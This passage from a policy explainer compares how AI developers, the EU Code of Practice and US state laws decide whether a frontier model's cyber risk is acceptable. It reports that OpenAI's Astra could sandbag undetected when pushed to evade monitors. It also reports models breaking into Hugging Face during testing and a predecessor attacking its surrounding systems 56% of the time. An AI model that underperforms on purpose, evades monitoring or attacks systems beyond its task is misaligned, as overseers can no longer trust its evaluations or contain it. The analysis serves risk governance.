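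For a catastrophe without precedent, even a range for expected harm may be too precise. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* lists a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe about a cyberattack that leaves around 100 million Americans without power for roughly a week. That would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a power grid so far. If it cost $1 trillion, the expected harm would be $1 billion a year at a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, and $100 million at 1 in 10,000. At either probability, a century would probably pass without such an attack, so past experience can't show which figure is closer. The assessor should state the damage and the possible range of probabilities separately, because multiplying them would produce a figure that looks measured but depends on a guess.

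## Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

A developer that has estimated the harm its model could do must still choose whether to release, restrict, delay or withdraw it. The leading developers mostly base that choice on the model's capabilities rather than on an estimate of harm in dollars, because they can measure capabilities before release. They name dangerous capabilities in advance, test each new model for them, and promise particular precautions if a model has them.

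### How a test result became a release

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026 is the fullest public example of deciding whether a model's risk is acceptable. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, judges whether a model has reached the "High" or "Critical" capability level. If it has, the group reviews the safeguards and can recommend release, ask for more tests or propose tighter conditions. The company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

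Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's models had improved their score on a capture-the-flag exercise from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, and that the company was planning as though each new model could reach the High risk level. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI thus acted when it could no longer exclude the danger, without waiting to confirm it. After its models broke into Hugging Face, it had also stopped some training for two weeks, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported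 that its largest planned training run was still on hold. That run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, and two days later it released the model.

The evidence for the rating was strong but did not match the threshold exactly. Astra scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor. Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and OpenAI reports that the model found new flaws in both and built working exploits from them. The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", so the rating depended on a judgement that success on these two would carry over to others, which erred on the side of caution.

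The decision to release is harder to check. When a model reaches the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Version 2 of the framework, published in April 2025, contains no such standard, though it says OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level. In August 2026, OpenAI was still promising a revision. It has described Astra's safeguards in some detail, but outsiders have no standard to compare them with that OpenAI wrote before it knew how Astra would perform.

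OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. This behavior, called *sandbagging*, is a serious problem for any system of thresholds because a model that hides a capability can appear to fall below a threshold. The framework addresses this by assuming the highest capability the model might plausibly have. Other evidence was more reassuring. In a test with planted temptations and no cyber safeguards, the predecessor tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

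Developers also have to make this decision at several points, not only at release. The Hugging Face break-in, for instance, happened during internal testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* now sets out separate precautions for research, use by staff and release to customers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Ideally, this documentation would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those that aviation and nuclear power companies write. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and accepts that it will be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI.

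### Three developers' thresholds

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish quite different rules.

| | Capability named | Evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | Automated tests, with expert tests where needed | Safeguards before release and before large-scale internal use |
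| OpenAI, Critical | Makes zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | The same | No further development until safeguards meet a Critical standard |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Early-warning tests and expert assessments, with an alert before the level is reached | Safeguards, a safety case and an internal review before outside release |
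| Anthropic | No cyber threshold in version 3.0 of its policy | Risk Reports, with provision for external review | Decided case by case |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not for cyber capabilities. Anthropic still withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April. Without a cyber threshold, however, outsiders had no published rule for checking that decision or the decision to put Fable 5 on general sale two months later. Anthropic has revised the policy repeatedly since version 3.0 took effect in February, reaching version 3.4 in July, so any comparison should be tied to a specific version.

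OpenAI's High level is the clearest example of a threshold about scale. It describes the danger that a model will increase the volume of existing attacks and upset the balance between attackers and defenders, which could happen even if no single attack became worse. Its Critical level is mainly about what one attacker could do, such as hacking military or industrial systems. Google DeepMind's wording could cover both dangers, since "expected harm" can include small gains spread over many users, while "high impact cyber attacks" suggests large individual attacks.

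Even the High level belongs to a framework that covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. At SaferAI's estimate of $815,000 per victim, ransomware gangs would have to hit about 245,000 companies like Tarn to do $200 billion of damage. OpenAI also tracks only risks whose harm is immediate or impossible to remedy, and a blackout fits that description much better than a gradual rise in ransomware.

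Google DeepMind added a lower tier to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that might fill this gap. The tier, called Tracked Capability Levels, is for harm that is significant but not severe. The company has set such levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for models that might escape human control, but not for cyberattacks. It says it may add more levels later, and a cyber level would be a natural way to cover thousands of small break-ins.

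The two companies also differ on internal use. Google DeepMind requires its safeguards against cyber misuse only for release outside the company. It relies on background checks and access restrictions to stop staff from misusing a model, and has separate rules for models that act on their own. OpenAI already requires protection against a misbehaving model before large-scale internal use at the High level. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's approach looks more prudent for models that attack computers during testing.

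### When a rival has already released something similar

A developer may argue that its model adds little risk because criminals can already use an equally good one. This argument has become more persuasive since Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performs about as well as Mythos 5 and refuses nothing. Google DeepMind explicitly takes other public models into account when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But when it decides whether a model has crossed its threshold, it compares the model with a world that has no generative AI. A model could therefore cross the threshold and still pass the final review because it adds little to the risk from models that are already public.

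OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards for the same reason, but on stricter terms. It must confirm that a rival has released a model of High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, judge that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Such a condition helps because many small increases in harm can add up to a large one. If ten developers each release a model that raises expected harm by 2%, and each calls its own share negligible, together they raise expected harm by about 22%.

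Who makes the judgement matters as much as the wording. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the lower tier but criticises Google DeepMind for relying on internal judgement "with limited external accountability". The criticism applies fairly widely. At OpenAI, too, the people who assess the danger of a release work for the company that profits from it.

### The European procedure

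The EU's Code of Practice sets out a repeated process for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. A developer that signs the Code first *identifies* the systemic risks its model could create, and must always include cyber offence. It then *analyses* each risk using model tests, scenarios of how harm might occur, information about the wider world, estimates of probability and severity, and monitoring after release.

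The next step is *acceptance*, in which the developer compares the results with criteria it wrote beforehand, including measurable tiers of capability, and leaves a safety margin for error. If it finds the risk acceptable, it can go ahead. Otherwise, it has to *reduce* the risk by adding safeguards, narrowing access or keeping the model off the market, and then repeat the analysis. It documents all this in a report to the European Commission's AI Office. The Code doesn't set a numerical limit on cyber risk, so two developers can follow it faithfully and reach different decisions about similar models.

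Signatories also agree to report serious incidents, within these limits:

| Type of incident | First report after the developer learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, basic rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

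Until an incident is resolved, the developer sends an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of the resolution.

The time limit for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it, so a short limit does little good without a duty to monitor. Anthropic, for example, discovered its models' break-ins about three months after the first one. Incident reports also provide little information about large numbers of minor crimes, because a developer rarely learns what happened to the victims of its customers' crimes.

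### "A single incident"

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines danger more narrowly. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident". For cyberattacks, the model must also carry out the attack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

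Suppose that criminals use a model to rob 2,000 companies separately, and each company loses $815,000. The total is $1.63 billion, but no single incident comes near $1 billion, so the losses fall outside the definition. If a worm caused the same losses in one night without human direction, they would probably fall inside it. If a single autonomous system attacked the same companies over several months, lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether that was one incident or 2,000.

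The condition about human oversight also excludes many attacks. The Binance thieves took more than six times the required sum in one incident, but people directed the theft. The Seoul gang would meet neither condition. SB 53 is therefore better suited to a catastrophic autonomous attack than to criminals who commit more crimes with a model's help.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state's legislature passed in June 2025 covered "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage, and the harm didn't have to come from a single incident. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Later amendments dropped that ban and matched the definition to California's, which requires the harm to come from a single incident. Thousands of small attacks therefore don't count under either law,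 however much harm they do in total.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Developers that must publish a safety framework | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, more for later ones |

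Both are mainly transparency laws. They require a large developer to publish its own rules and follow them, which lets a regulator enforce those rules. Neither law limits how much cyber risk a model may pose.

European law does not require the harm to come from a single incident, so repeated small harms can count if they meet the rest of the definition. A company that operates in both California and Europe has to distinguish the two definitions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses "systemic" for both California's catastrophic risks and Europe's systemic risks. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* summarises the definition as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. That summary omits the European definition, which can cover cumulative harm.

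### Who can change what

No developer can make these decisions work alone. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October 2026, asks governments to require that developers, companies that host models, companies that build products on them, and users each secure the systems they control. It also blames decades-old problems such as insecure software and underfunded maintenance. OpenAI benefits from spreading the responsibility, but the division does match what each party can do.

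| Who | What they can change | What remains beyond their reach |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Access, safeguards, monitoring, whether to publish parameters | Flaws in other companies' software |
| Companies that host open-weight models | Who uses their computers, and for what | Copies running elsewhere |
| Software makers | Flaws, default settings, automatic updates | Customers who refuse an update |
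| Infrastructure operators | Installation, backups, manual ways of working, choice of suppliers | Flaws inside a supplier's product |
| Regulators | Minimum standards, shared incident data, limits on dependence on one supplier | Attackers abroad |
| Police and prosecutors | Offenders they can identify and arrest | Offenders they can't reach |

Tarn's customers can reduce the risk too. The supermarkets can hire some hauliers that use different software, so that one flaw can't stop every delivery. If they have no commercial reason to pay for that, a regulator may have to require it, because much of the harm from empty shelves falls on the public.

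Prosecution remains necessary because it removes active gangs, can recover stolen money and deters other criminals. Its deterrent effect is stronger when attacks are cheap. In the earlier example, an attempt cost $50 and the fear of prison added the equivalent of $100. If police doubled the chance of conviction, the fear would add $200, and the criminal's average profit from attacking the town council would fall from $110 to $10 per attempt.

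But police can't easily double that chance for gangs in countries that refuse to extradite them, and state hackers may not fear arrest at all. A region with 150 gangs will also still have 150 if police break up 20 in a year and 20 new ones form because attacks are still profitable.

### The cost to defenders

The main objection to strict limits is that they also take tools away from people who repair software. When OpenAI released Astra, it expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately intended. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's admission that they would prevent some legitimate security work. The loss is worst during what OpenAI calls the "defender's window", before strong attack capabilities become widely available.

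The usual reply is graded access, as with Astra, which went first to a small group of testers for advanced security work and then to more vetted defenders. Whether this is better than uniform limits depends on how much each policy takes from either side. The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars a year:

| Policy | Extra damage from attackers | Damage that defenders prevent | Net change |
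|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 100 | 60 | +40 |
| Strict limits for everyone | 30 | 20 | +10 |
| Strict limits, with vetted access | 35 | 55 | −20 |
| Strict limits for everyone, but attackers use an open-weight model | 90 | 20 | +70 |

Vetted access does best here even though it lets through slightly more misuse. In the last row, strict limits are worse than none because attackers can switch to an open-weight model that most defenders don't use. Defenders could download it too, but a company with one IT manager is unlikely to run it well. A developer should therefore review its limits whenever a comparable open-weight model appears. It could tighten them on tasks where its own model is still ahead and loosen them where they now mostly obstruct defenders.

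Graded access resolves the objection only for applicants who can pass the vetting, which is hard for a company like Tarn. A developer that defends its restrictions by pointing to vetted access should publish how many applicants it accepts, how long they wait and which kinds of organisation it turns away.

### A checklist for a published assessment

1. **Conditions.** Did the testers state the exact version of the model, its tools and budget, the number of attempts, and whether the safeguards were on?
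2. **Scenario.** Did they name an attacker, a target, the stage at which the model helps and the likely damage, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends?
3. **Threshold.** Did the developer set its threshold, and the safeguards that go with it, before it saw the results?
4. **Comparison.** Is the baseline a world without AI, or one with the models that criminals already have? A good assessment gives both.
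5. **Scale.** Did the assessors estimate the effect on all attackers together, or only the help that one attacker gets?
6. **Shared failures.** Did they estimate separately the chance that one flaw disables many organisations?
7. **Defence.** Did they count fixes that customers have installed, or only flaws that a model has found?
8. **Independence.** Who outside the company checked the work, what could they see, and could the company edit their findings?
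9. **Reversal.** What evidence would make the developer restrict or withdraw the model, and would it still be able to? After publishing the parameters, it would not.
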